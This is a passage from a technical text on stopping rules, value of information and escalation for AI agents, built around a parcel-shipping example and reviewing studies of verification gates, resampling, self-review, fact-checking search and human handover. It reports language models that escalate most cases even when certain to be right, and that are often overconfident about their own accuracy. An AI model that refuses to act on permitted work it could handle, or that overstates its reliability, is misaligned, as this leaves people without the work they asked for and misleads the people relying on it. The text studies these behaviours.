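The first formula holds because every sequence of reports that ends at the lower limit is *A* times as likely for a stale address as for a good one. The total chance of passing a stale address (β), summed over all such sequences, is therefore *A* times the chance of passing a good one (1 − α). The same argument at the upper limit gives the second formula. Both formulas are exact for the parcel because its ratio always lands on a limit, but they are approximate when a ratio jumps past one. The rule rejects 1.1% of good addresses and passes 11% of stale ones, and putting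 these rates into the formulas gives the original limits of 1/9 and 81.

An operator who knows the losses from shipping and declining can instead use them and the price of a lookup to calculate the limits, and then derive the error rates from those limits. If a lookup cost 0.1 instead of 1, the agent should ship only when clean reports outnumber warnings by two and decline only when warnings outnumber clean reports by three. Its expected loss would be 1.18. At the original price but with *L* = 1,000, the agent should also wait until clean reports outnumber warnings by two before it ships. Its expected loss is then 4.54, compared with 8 when only one lookup was available and it had to decline without checking.

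### Working backwards, and shortcuts

The figures in the first table come from a recursion. Let *V* be the expected loss of a case when the agent makes the best choices from now on. Then

*V*(now) = the smaller of the loss from stopping now and *c* + Σ Pr(report) × *V*(after that report).

With no checks left, *V* is the loss from stopping. That gives *V* with one check left, which gives *V* with two left, and so on. For the parcel, the expected loss is 3.44 with one or two lookups allowed, 3.21 with three and 3.19 with five. After a warning, the agent would need both a second and a third lookup, so allowing only the second doesn't reduce the expected loss.

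Wang and colleagues write the same recursion for an agent with a total budget and checks that differ in reliability and in how much of the budget they use. The agent can run each check only once. The number of possible sequences of checks grows so quickly that the researchers use the full calculation only as a benchmark for faster methods.

Most designers use a fast method that treats each computation as the last. Russell and Wefald's *value of computation*, as Callaway and colleagues define it in full, also counts the benefits and costs of the best computations to run afterwards. The one-step method gives the right answer when each further computation helps less than the one before, and otherwise it stops too soon. In the tornado problem, one simulation may be too noisy to show that a city's residents can safely stay, although two or more could.

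De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used a version of this quantity to train models to reason more briefly. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the probability of the known correct answer, minus a penalty for length, and trained the model on the chains that scored above average. The models wrote 23% to 45% fewer tokens than with standard prompting or an earlier training method, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The trained model tends to stop sooner, but the training does not make it calculate whether another step is worthwhile on a new question.

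The value of continuing to check, before subtracting the price of the checks, is at least the one-step value and at most the value of perfect information, both of which are easy to calculate. After two warnings, the parcel has a 90% chance of a stale address. Perfect information would then be worth 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8, less than the price of one lookup, so the agent can decline without further calculation. After one warning, the lower and upper limits are 0 and 4, so they don't settle whether to keep checking.

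Callaway and colleagues built a stopping rule that estimates the value of continuing as a weighted mixture of these two limits, the one-step value and the value of perfect information, minus a multiple of the penalty for gathering evidence. The rule learns the weights from simulated cases. They tested it on a yes-or-no prediction for which the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence. At every penalty where the best policy gathered more than one piece, the mixture earned 6.78% to 35.8% more reward than the one-step rule, and it was never more than 5.19% below the best possible policy. The value of perfect information had the larger weight when the penalty was small, but its weight fell to zero when the penalty was large, where the one-step rule was accurate by itself. Stopping too early is therefore mainly a concern when each check uses few resources and provides only weak evidence.

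Wang and colleagues' gate uses a different shortcut. It calculates the one-step value of every check within its budget and runs the best one if that value is positive. Otherwise, it looks for a check that would be worthwhile if one more could follow, and stops if there is none. For the parcel, this two-step fallback finds the 6.72 after a first warning and produces the best rule. It can still stop too early. With lookups at 0.1, an agent that has had two warnings needs three clean reports before it can ship, so looking two steps ahead shows no benefit. The gate would decline and lose 8, although continuing has an expected loss of 7.46.

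### Stopping rules in simulated agents

Wang and colleagues tested the gate on 640 ToolSandbox cases, running each with three sets of random check results. They compared it with a static policy that had the same probabilities, prices and reliabilities but chose all its checks before any results came in.

| Policy | Cost of checks per case | Harmful actions let through | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
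| Always proceed | 0 | 66.67% | 100% |
| Always verify | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% |
| Static choice of checks | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% |
| The gate, choosing again after each report | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% |

The gate spent 33.9% less on checks than the static policy, and both let through every safe action that the agent had originally proposed. The always-verify policy spent the most of the four and still led to harm in almost a quarter of cases, because it went ahead after its checks without assessing whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

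The agent also made savings of 42.3% and 58.9% with two other language models. Coverage rose by 5.33 percentage points with the first model, stayed the same with the second and fell by 5.68 points with the third.

The two-step fallback made a much larger difference than the choice between static and adaptive checking. It raised the share of safe actions the gate let through from 17% to 100%, and the gate allowed no harmful actions with or without it. The average cost of checks rose from 0.059 to 1.213. Without the fallback, the gate had hardly been checking, because for most actions no single check could change its decision. This can happen when an action depends on two remembered facts. For example, sending a text message requires both the right number and a working phone connection, and confirming one leaves the other in doubt. These figures come from the development cases on which Wang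 and colleagues also chose the gate's settings, so they may overstate the fallback's benefit, but the increase is too large for tuning alone to explain.

On the ToolSandbox test cases, the gate's results matched those of an exact planner that solved the full recursion from the same information. Many of those cases were simple, so Wang and colleagues made 2,000 harder ones with more facts to check, overlapping checks and a wider range of prices and reliabilities. In this comparison the gate worked without its two-step fallback:

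| Policy | Cost of checks | Cases with more than one check | Total loss, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 0% | 0.682 |
| Always verify | 14.25 | 100% | 0.890 |
| Static choice | 3.75 | 0% | 0.455 |
| One step ahead | 4.01 | 6.8% | 0.424 |
| Exact planner | 2.55 | 38.4% | 0.381 |

Checking everything did worse than not checking at all. A rule that looked one step ahead closed about 42% of the gap between the static policy and the exact planner. The planner ran multiple checks more than five times as often as the one-step rule but spent 36% less on checks overall, probably because it started with a cheap check and ran a more expensive one only when the first result justified it. The one-step rule undervalues a cheap first check because it ignores the value of any checks that could follow.

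The results were weaker on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Wang and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks with accurate and with outdated memories, using only the core of the gate. Each action had one combined condition and one combined check, so the gate could not choose among checks or look two steps ahead. It spent 21.3% less on checks than the static policy, but it let through 70.5% of safe actions instead of 72.6%, and the agent completed 28% of tasks instead of 30.5%. It allowed harmful actions in 7.9% of cases, compared with 8.4% for the static policy. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide, so these small differences don't show which policy is better. The much lower rate of harm on ToolSandbox may depend on how well ToolSandbox's checks and losses fit the gate's model.

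### Sampling until an answer is good enough

A language model can also produce several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. The operator has to decide when to stop generating answers. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in the 1970s, describing it as a search through closed boxes. Each box holds a prize of unknown value and has a fee for opening it, and the searcher keeps only the best prize found.

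Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value*, τ. This is the prize at which the searcher would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box, so it satisfies

expected value of max(*v* − τ, 0) = price of opening,

where *v* is the prize inside. If all the boxes are alike, the searcher opens them until one has a prize of at least τ. For example, if scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is (1 − τ)²/2. At a price of 0.02 per answer, τ is 0.8, and the searcher needs five answers on average. At a price of 0.005, τ is 0.9 and the average is ten.

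Looking one step ahead is enough here. As the best answer so far gets better, another answer is likely to improve on it by less, so if the next answer isn't worth getting, neither is any longer sequence of answers. The parcel with a warning was different because a first clean report made the next lookup more valuable.

If the boxes differ, the searcher opens the one with the highest τ first, which need not be the one with the highest average prize. Suppose a second model costs 0.01 to try and gives a perfect answer one time in ten and a worthless one otherwise. Its average score is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first model at 0.02, but its reservation value is 0.9, so the searcher should try it first. If its answer is worthless, the searcher has lost only 0.01 and can still try the other model.

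In practice, nobody knows in advance how the scores for a new prompt will vary. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a program that estimates this while sampling. After a minimum number of answers, the program fits a curve to the scores above the median and calculates an upper estimate of τ. It stops once the best score exceeds that estimate. The upper estimate guards against stopping too early because of a few unrepresentative answers, and it falls towards the true value as answers accumulate.

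Scores also mean different things on different prompts, so the program compares each answer with an estimate of the best 1% of answers the same model would produce for that prompt. An answer at or above that level counts as fully acceptable, and lower-scoring answers count for less.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. For target acceptance rates of 75% or more, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer answers to reach the same reward-model scores as generating a fixed number every time, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how the method handles answers that score well but are wrong.

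### When wrong answers pass the check

That kind of error puts a limit on repeated sampling. Suppose a program generates solutions until one passes a set of tests. Each attempt is right with probability *s*, and the tests pass every right solution and a share *f* of wrong ones. The solution that the program finally returns is right with probability

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so continuing longer doesn't change how often the returned solution is right. With *f* = 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time returns a right solution 94% of the time. A model that is right 30% of the time does so 81% of the time, and one that is right 5% of the time does so 34% of the time.

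Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the original tests. For several of these models, solutions that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

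They then assigned a value of 1 to a correct solution and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to a wrong solution that passed, with nothing gained or lost if no solution passed. Computation carried no penalty. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five attempts per problem for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The best limit varied between models, and some benefited from many more attempts when the penalty was low.

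More attempts can do harm even when they use no resources, because a failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with *s* = 0.8, and half are hard, with *s* = 0.02, while *f* is 0.1 and accepting a wrong solution has a value of −4. An attempt is worth 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 on an easy problem and 0.02 − 4 × 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.37 on a hard one. A first attempt on a random problem is worth 0.17 on average. If no solution passes, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 83%, and a second attempt is worth −0.19, so the program should stop and withhold an answer.

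The formula applies to any check that passes some wrong solutions, including checks on current models. The limit of five attempts comes from 2024 models and tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen with tests written by models. In *Veritas*, generated tests accepted 45% of correct solutions and 11% of deliberately damaged ones. If they treated a model's own mistakes the same way, a model that is right 30% of the time would return a correct solution 64% of the time. If the tests accepted every correct solution and still passed 11% of wrong ones, the figure would be 80%. Rejecting correct solutions therefore uses up attempts and also gives wrong solutions more chances to pass.

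Unlike more attempts, a better check raises the limit. If an independent second set of tests also passes only 10% of wrong solutions, the model that is right 30% of the time returns a correct solution 98% of the time.

### When a second look changes the answer

Many systems have a model review its own answer and correct it if necessary. This review can fix a wrong answer, leave the answer unchanged, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted how often each happens with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The model first solved each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. It then had to review its answer by devising at least two checks specific to it, such as substituting it back into the equations, and change the answer only if the checks failed.

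These are the results of giving every answer a second look, as shares of all questions (the repairs follow from the other columns):

| Questions | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after the second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 72.3% |

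On GSM8K, the second look more than doubled the number of tokens without improving the results. On CommonsenseQA, it turned more than three correct answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrected. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that free information never has a negative value on average, because the proof assumes that the decision-maker can ignore a report, and a system that always adopts the revised answer can't.

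Most of the useful repairs were to unfinished answers. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 first attempts ran out of tokens. Only 15.8% of those were right, and the second look raised this to 52.6%. Among the 1,281 completed attempts, the second look lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. An operator doesn't need the right answer to see whether an attempt finished, so they can use this to decide where to look again.

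Dip and colleagues' program, SEVRA, makes that decision. They recorded the effects of second looks on 2,000 training problems and trained a small model to predict from the problem and the first attempt whether another look would repair the answer. They compared it with giving the solver a limit of 8,192 tokens at the start and no second look:

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens per problem | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per problem |
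|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short first attempt only | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Second look at every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Second look chosen by SEVRA | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

SEVRA rechecked 48.2% of the MATH500 answers and 3% of the GSM8K answers. It changed 1% of MATH500 answers from right to wrong, less than half as many as always rechecking did, and none on GSM8K. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the attempt and whether it had finished was almost as accurate as SEVRA, at 75.9% on MATH500.

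The longer first attempt matched SEVRA's accuracy on both sets with fewer tokens. On GSM8K it used fewer tokens than even the short attempt, because fewer problems hit the token limit and needed an extra step to extract an answer. Much of what the second look fixed was therefore caused by the 4,096-token limit. Dip and colleagues advise operators to set a suitable limit for the first attempt before adding second looks, and to reserve second looks for systems that need explicit checks or a record of why an answer changed.

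### Estimating the value of another search

SEVRA learned from problems with known answers. A system that checks factual claims may never find out whether its verdicts were right, so it needs some other evidence that searching again is worthwhile. Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, propose a method called SEAC. After each search for evidence, it calculates

score = risk of stopping + estimated gain from another search − cost of a search,

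and searches again if the score is above a fixed threshold. The risk of stopping, between 0 and 1, depends on the system's confidence, how much of the claim the evidence covers and whether the sources conflict. The estimated gain is an average over the 20 most similar past cases in which the system searched again. For each, SEAC records how much the risk fell and the quality of the evidence rose, minus the cost of the search. None of this uses the right answer.

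Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not an exact value of information, and the difference can affect decisions. The score counts the whole risk of stopping as a reason to search, including any part that a search can't remove. Suppose the risk is 0.9 and past searches in similar cases changed nothing. With SEAC's cost of 0.10, the estimated gain is −0.10 and the score is 0.9 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.70. That is above the threshold of 0.56, so SEAC would search again even though past results suggest no benefit, whereas a value-of-information rule would stop.

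The method was more accurate than the best alternative on all three sets of claims in the test:

| Claims | SEAC | Best alternative | Corrected *p*-value | Extra searches per claim (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (300 scientific claims) | 71.3% | 66.7% | 0.174 | 1.00 (2) |
| LIAR (2,297 political claims) | 65.4% | 63.3% | 0.024 | 1.00 (1) |
| FEVER (19,998 claims checked against Wikipedia) | 64.0% | 60.9% | below 0.001 | 0.64 (1) |

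The SciFact result is inconclusive. On LIAR, SEAC used nearly all of its allowance of one extra search per claim, so its advantage there can't come from choosing which claims to search again. FEVER is the only dataset on which it often skipped the extra search.

Other methods that could search again did much worse with the same limit, reaching at most 39.0%, 59.2% and 41.6% on the three sets. They also wrote their search queries differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Tests that changed parts of the score on SciFact give more direct evidence. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.5% when the researchers shuffled the past cases so they no longer matched the current claim, and to 60.7% when SEAC used only its uncertainty. Past experience of similar searches therefore seems to help, though the drop from shuffling was about eight of 300 claims.

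## Deciding when to hand a case to a person or a stronger model

When a parcel is doubtful, the agent can run more lookups or pass the case to another reviewer, such as a shipping clerk or a stronger model that costs more to run. Escalating adds a loss of *e* for the reviewer's time and the delay, and *q* is the chance that the case then ends correctly. In the running example, *e* is 2, and a case that still ends wrong adds the full loss of 100.

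### Chow's rule

Suppose the reviewer never makes a mistake. Shipping the parcel has an expected loss of *pL*, and escalating loses *e* whether the address is good or stale. The agent should therefore escalate instead of shipping when *pL* is greater than *e*, or

*p* > *e*/*L*.

This is Chow's rule for rejecting an input. For the valuable parcel it gives a threshold of 2 / 100, so a perfect clerk should see every parcel of that value with more than a 2% chance of a stale address. At a 10% chance, escalation replaces an expected loss of 10 with a certain loss of 2. The threshold falls as the stakes rise, from 20% for a parcel with *L* = 10 to 0.2% for one with *L* = 1,000.

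"Right" here means the parcel reaches the correct address, so the clerk must be able to find that address. A perfect clerk who could only hold back the stale parcels would still lose 8 on each, which would raise the average loss from 2 to 2.8.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, escalating loses *e* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Setting this against *pL* and dividing by *L* gives the general rule. The agent should escalate instead of acting when

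*p* > (1 − *q*) + *e*/*L*.

| Reviewer is right (*q*) | Escalate instead of shipping if *p* exceeds | Expected loss from escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2 |
| 95% | 7% | 7 |
| 90% | 12% | 12 |

If there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, sending the case to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time is better than shipping unchecked, but sending it to one who is right 90% of the time is worse.

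As the stakes rise, *e*/*L* approaches zero, but the reviewer's error rate, 1 − *q*, doesn't change. An agent with a 4% chance of error should therefore never hand the case to a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, however high the stakes and even if the review is free.

The option to decline also limits how useful a fallible reviewer can be. At *L* = 100, escalating beats declining only if *q* is above 0.94. At *L* = 1,000, *q* would have to exceed 0.994. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time (*q* = 0.95) would then leave an expected loss of 52, compared with 8 for declining. The common policy of sending the most dangerous cases to a person can therefore do worse than declining them, unless declining also does serious harm.

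The lookup sets a higher standard still. Looking up the address and following the report has an expected loss of 3.44, so escalating every parcel is better only if 2 + 100(1 − *q*) is below 3.44, which requires *q* to be above about 0.986. But the agent doesn't have to choose between the two. It can look up every address and escalate only after a warning:

| Policy | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 0.98 | *q* = 0.99 | *q* = 1 |
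|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every parcel | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Look up, decline after a warning | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Look up, escalate after a warning | 3.26 | 2.72 | 2.54 | 2.36 |

With this third option, escalating every parcel is best only if *q* is above about 0.996.

The last row assumes that the reviewer is as reliable on flagged parcels as on the rest, which may not be true. Suppose a clerk is right about 99% of all parcels, but all the mistakes are on parcels with stale addresses, and the clerk gets one in ten of those wrong. Half of the flagged parcels have stale addresses, so the clerk is right about only 95% of flagged parcels. The combined policy then loses 3.26 per parcel, more than the 3 lost by escalating everything. An operator should measure *q* on the kind of case the agent would escalate, and under a realistic workload, because overloaded reviewers make more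 mistakes.

### Whether language models escalate at the right point

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight language models from four families choose between acting on their own prediction and escalating to a person when nobody tells them how serious an error would be. The models made this choice after predicting whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether people would label a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer.

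The result could depend on the model's opinion of its own ability as well as on its caution. To separate the two, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models an accuracy figure for each case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. They then fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Chow's rule turns each of these implicit thresholds into a ratio of *L* to *e*:

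| Model | Implicit threshold | An error counts as |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite number |

On the fitted line, the last two models would escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. Caution did not vary consistently with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models were not told how bad an error was compared with an escalation. But an error on the valuable parcel is as bad as 50 escalations, so the threshold there should be 98%, and the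 first six models would act too often. On a fifth task, a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of cases, and the accuracy figure had little effect on how often they escalated.

In other runs, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy of 80% was close to its true 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Overconfidence didn't predict how readily a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied accuracy, at 97%, but was among the models that escalated most readily. The method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of its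 accuracy in the same way as to a figure it has been given.

The next experiment made an error four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and counted how often two of the models made the better choice:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

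More thinking alone did not improve Qwen's escalation decisions. Its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful predictions. GPT-5-mini gained 8.5 points from thinking alone, less than from being given the cost ratio. Neither model could infer the correct 75% threshold without that ratio, so a better score in those runs only means that the model's default behavior happened to move closer to the threshold. The thinking runs also used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

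Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

That result depends on the supplied accuracy figure. Without it, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4. A made-up accuracy of 80% does little harm at a ratio of 50, where almost every case should go to a person, but at a ratio of 4 it puts nearly every case just above the threshold. The training taught the model to apply Chow's rule but did not improve its estimates of *p*. An operator would have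 to supply that estimate, for example from a calibrated score.

### Handing over in the middle of an answer

A small model can also hand a case over before finishing its answer, which avoids completing a failing attempt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as the same kind of stopping problem as repeated lookups. The small model writes its answer in *T* steps, each with a penalty of κ. Each step gives some evidence about whether the finished answer will be right, such as how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over possible next words. A separate program, fitted to past answers known to be right or wrong, uses the evidence so far to estimate *p*, the probability that the answer will be wrong.

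The recursion is the same as for the lookups, except that stopping early means handing over:

*V*(now) = the smaller of *e* + (1 − *q*)*L* and κ + the average of *V*(next step).

At the last step, the system either hands over or gives the finished answer, which has an expected loss of *pL*. The result is a threshold for each step. Shaikh proves that the best policy has this form if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the answer will be right. The thresholds can rise or fall as the answer proceeds. A high price per step favours handing over early, while informative steps favour waiting.

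A simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer, and ignores the option of handing over later. Shaikh's simulation shows that this rule can perform badly. The small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The simple rule required an 82.8% chance of success at the first step, so it handed over 62% of cases almost immediately. Because the penalty for another step was so small, the full calculation kept going unless the chance of success fell below a threshold that rose from 2% to 8%. It applied the ordinary threshold of 75% only at the end.

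| Policy | Right answers | Computation | Total, with errors at 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the large model | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish every answer, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| One tuned threshold at every step | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Full calculation | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

Most of the saving came from stopping early with a sensible threshold. The full calculation improved on a single tuned threshold by only 0.002, though it needed no tuning. The other four policies were right more often than the large model alone, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this because the simulated large model was equally reliable on every question. Real large models do worse on harder questions.

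### What a wrong estimate of *p* adds to the loss

Shaikh also derives a limit on how much a bad estimate can cost. The argument has three steps:

1. At the right threshold, acting and escalating have the same expected loss. For every percentage point by which the true chance of error differs from the threshold, the gap between them grows by 1% of *L*.
2. An estimate does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, since otherwise the agent makes the right choice anyway.
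3. In that case the threshold lies between the estimate and the truth, so the truth is no further from the threshold than it is from the estimate.

The average excess loss is therefore at most *L* multiplied by the average size of the error in *p*. If estimates for the valuable parcel are off by 5 percentage points on average, the agent's average loss per parcel is at most 5 higher than with correct estimates. For example, with a perfect clerk and a threshold of 2%, an agent that estimates 1% when the truth is 6% ships the parcel and loses 6 on average instead of 2.

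Shaikh concludes that operators should improve the estimate before refining the rule, and calls confident mistakes the main danger. In the simulation, he gave some failing answers the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more help was needed.

### A small test with real models

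Shaikh then tried the approach on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand tasks to a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%.

The larger model was much less reliable on the tasks that the smaller model failed. It solved 54 of those 97 tasks (55.7%), while the totals imply that it solved about 96% of the tasks that the smaller model could already do. A rule that used 0.81 as *q* for every task would greatly overestimate the benefit of escalating the hard ones. Even perfect escalation could solve no more than 83.3% of all the tasks, because both models failed on the other 43.

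Handing over to the larger model mid-answer reached about 75% accuracy with 30.2% fewer tokens than finishing every answer before deciding whether to hand over. This method handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. It used slightly fewer tokens in total than the smaller model would have used alone, but each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation, so fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean less computation.

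Early decisions also rest on weak evidence. The estimate was no better than chance at the start of an answer (AUROC 0.51) and reached 0.76 only at the end. The test was a single run with one pair of models and one set of tasks. It used the same threshold at every step, so it supports stopping early but does not test the recursion on real models.

### Passing a case from a small model to a large one to a person

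When a case can go first to a stronger model and then to a person, each handover needs its own threshold. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built such a chain from a small Llama model, a larger one and a human expert. Before the first handover, the larger model reads the small model's answer and judges whether it is correct, which takes much less computation than writing a new answer.

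On easy school science questions, the chain gained 118% more accuracy per unit of computation than moving cases to the larger model at random, and on harder science questions it gained 38% more. On two sets of medical questions the differences were 6% and −4%, with standard errors of more than 9 points, so there was no clear benefit. When the small model judged its own answers, the chain did no better than moving cases at random on any of the four sets.

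The last handover, to the expert, happens when the estimated chance of error is uncertain, rather than when it is high, as under Chow's rule. The system could therefore release an answer with a well-established 40% chance of error. Fanconi and van der Schaar set the penalty for a consultation at a tenth of the penalty for an error and counted no errors by the expert, so under Chow's rule any answer with more than a 10% chance of error should have gone to the expert.

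### When review costs almost as much as an error

In the parcel example, a review costs little compared with a mistake, but this is often untrue of routine work. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied content moderation, where a language model labels posts and a person can review its labels. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and wage, and the cost of an error from the business the company would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by Chow's rule, a moderator should see a label only if it has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

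Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict whether each label from a language model was right, using the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had answered "inconclusive". On a set of English texts, the predictor generally found errors better than simple measures such as the gap in probability between the top two labels. They report that for GPT-4o-mini it cut costs from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every label.

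Those dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The formula behind them charges for every missed error and also subtracts the avoided loss for every caught one, so each caught error counts twice. The published accuracy scores make it possible to recount. For GPT-4o-mini, 150 of about 900 labels were wrong:

| Policy | Labels reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total loss, in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
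| Trust every label | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Review if the top two labels are close | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Review if the trained predictor expects an error | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The predictor still does far better than the simple measure, but it reduces total loss by only about 7% compared with no review. Review lowers total loss only if more than 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong. The share was 71% for GPT-4o-mini but only 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where review raised the total loss to about 184, from 150 when every label was trusted. These totals assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

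On a second set, which contained videos in 12 languages, the predictor helped only some of the models. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident and their confidence less accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of their main results. They also let a model give one of two reasons when it couldn't decide. Cases with insufficient evidence went to a senior reviewer, and cases the moderation policy didn't cover went to the people who write the policy, since another reviewer would have the same difficulty.

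### Asking for one fact instead of handing over the decision

Sometimes the agent could decide well if it had one more fact. Asking a person for that fact takes less of their time than handing over the case, but the agent remains responsible for every other source of error.

Whether the agent should ask the customer or escalate to a clerk depends on how much of the risk the customer's answer can remove. Suppose the customer can always give the correct address, and asking adds a loss of 1. If a stale address is the only possible error, the agent should ask, because it then ships every parcel correctly for a total loss of 1, while escalating to a clerk who is right 99% of the time gives a loss of 3. Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that the 10% chance of error consists of a 6% chance of a stale address and a 4% chance of the wrong item in the box. The customer can't see into the box,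 so asking gives a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. The clerk can check both the address and the item, so escalating still gives a loss of 3 and is the better choice.

Dong and colleagues built an agent that asks the question with the highest net value of information and acts once no question has a positive net value. Its language model estimates the probabilities of what the user might want and how each possible answer would change them. The method assumes a fixed set of questions and the same penalty for asking each one.

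Across 20 combinations of task, model and price, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18. It was weaker when questions were expensive. In a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, worth 1 and 10 points respectively, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as follows:

| Price per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
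| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

If its probabilities are correct, an agent that asks a question only when the net value of asking is positive can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The negative score at the highest price therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the score, because it makes an agent stop asking too soon. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for animals.

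Knowing which fact to ask for is a separate problem. *From Questions to Decisions* tests this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A person, or a program imitating one, has several facts that aren't in the records. For example, vehicle 1 may have to return by 10:00, which changes the best route, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which doesn't. The agent can ask about specific objects before it submits a plan, but a general question such as "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply.

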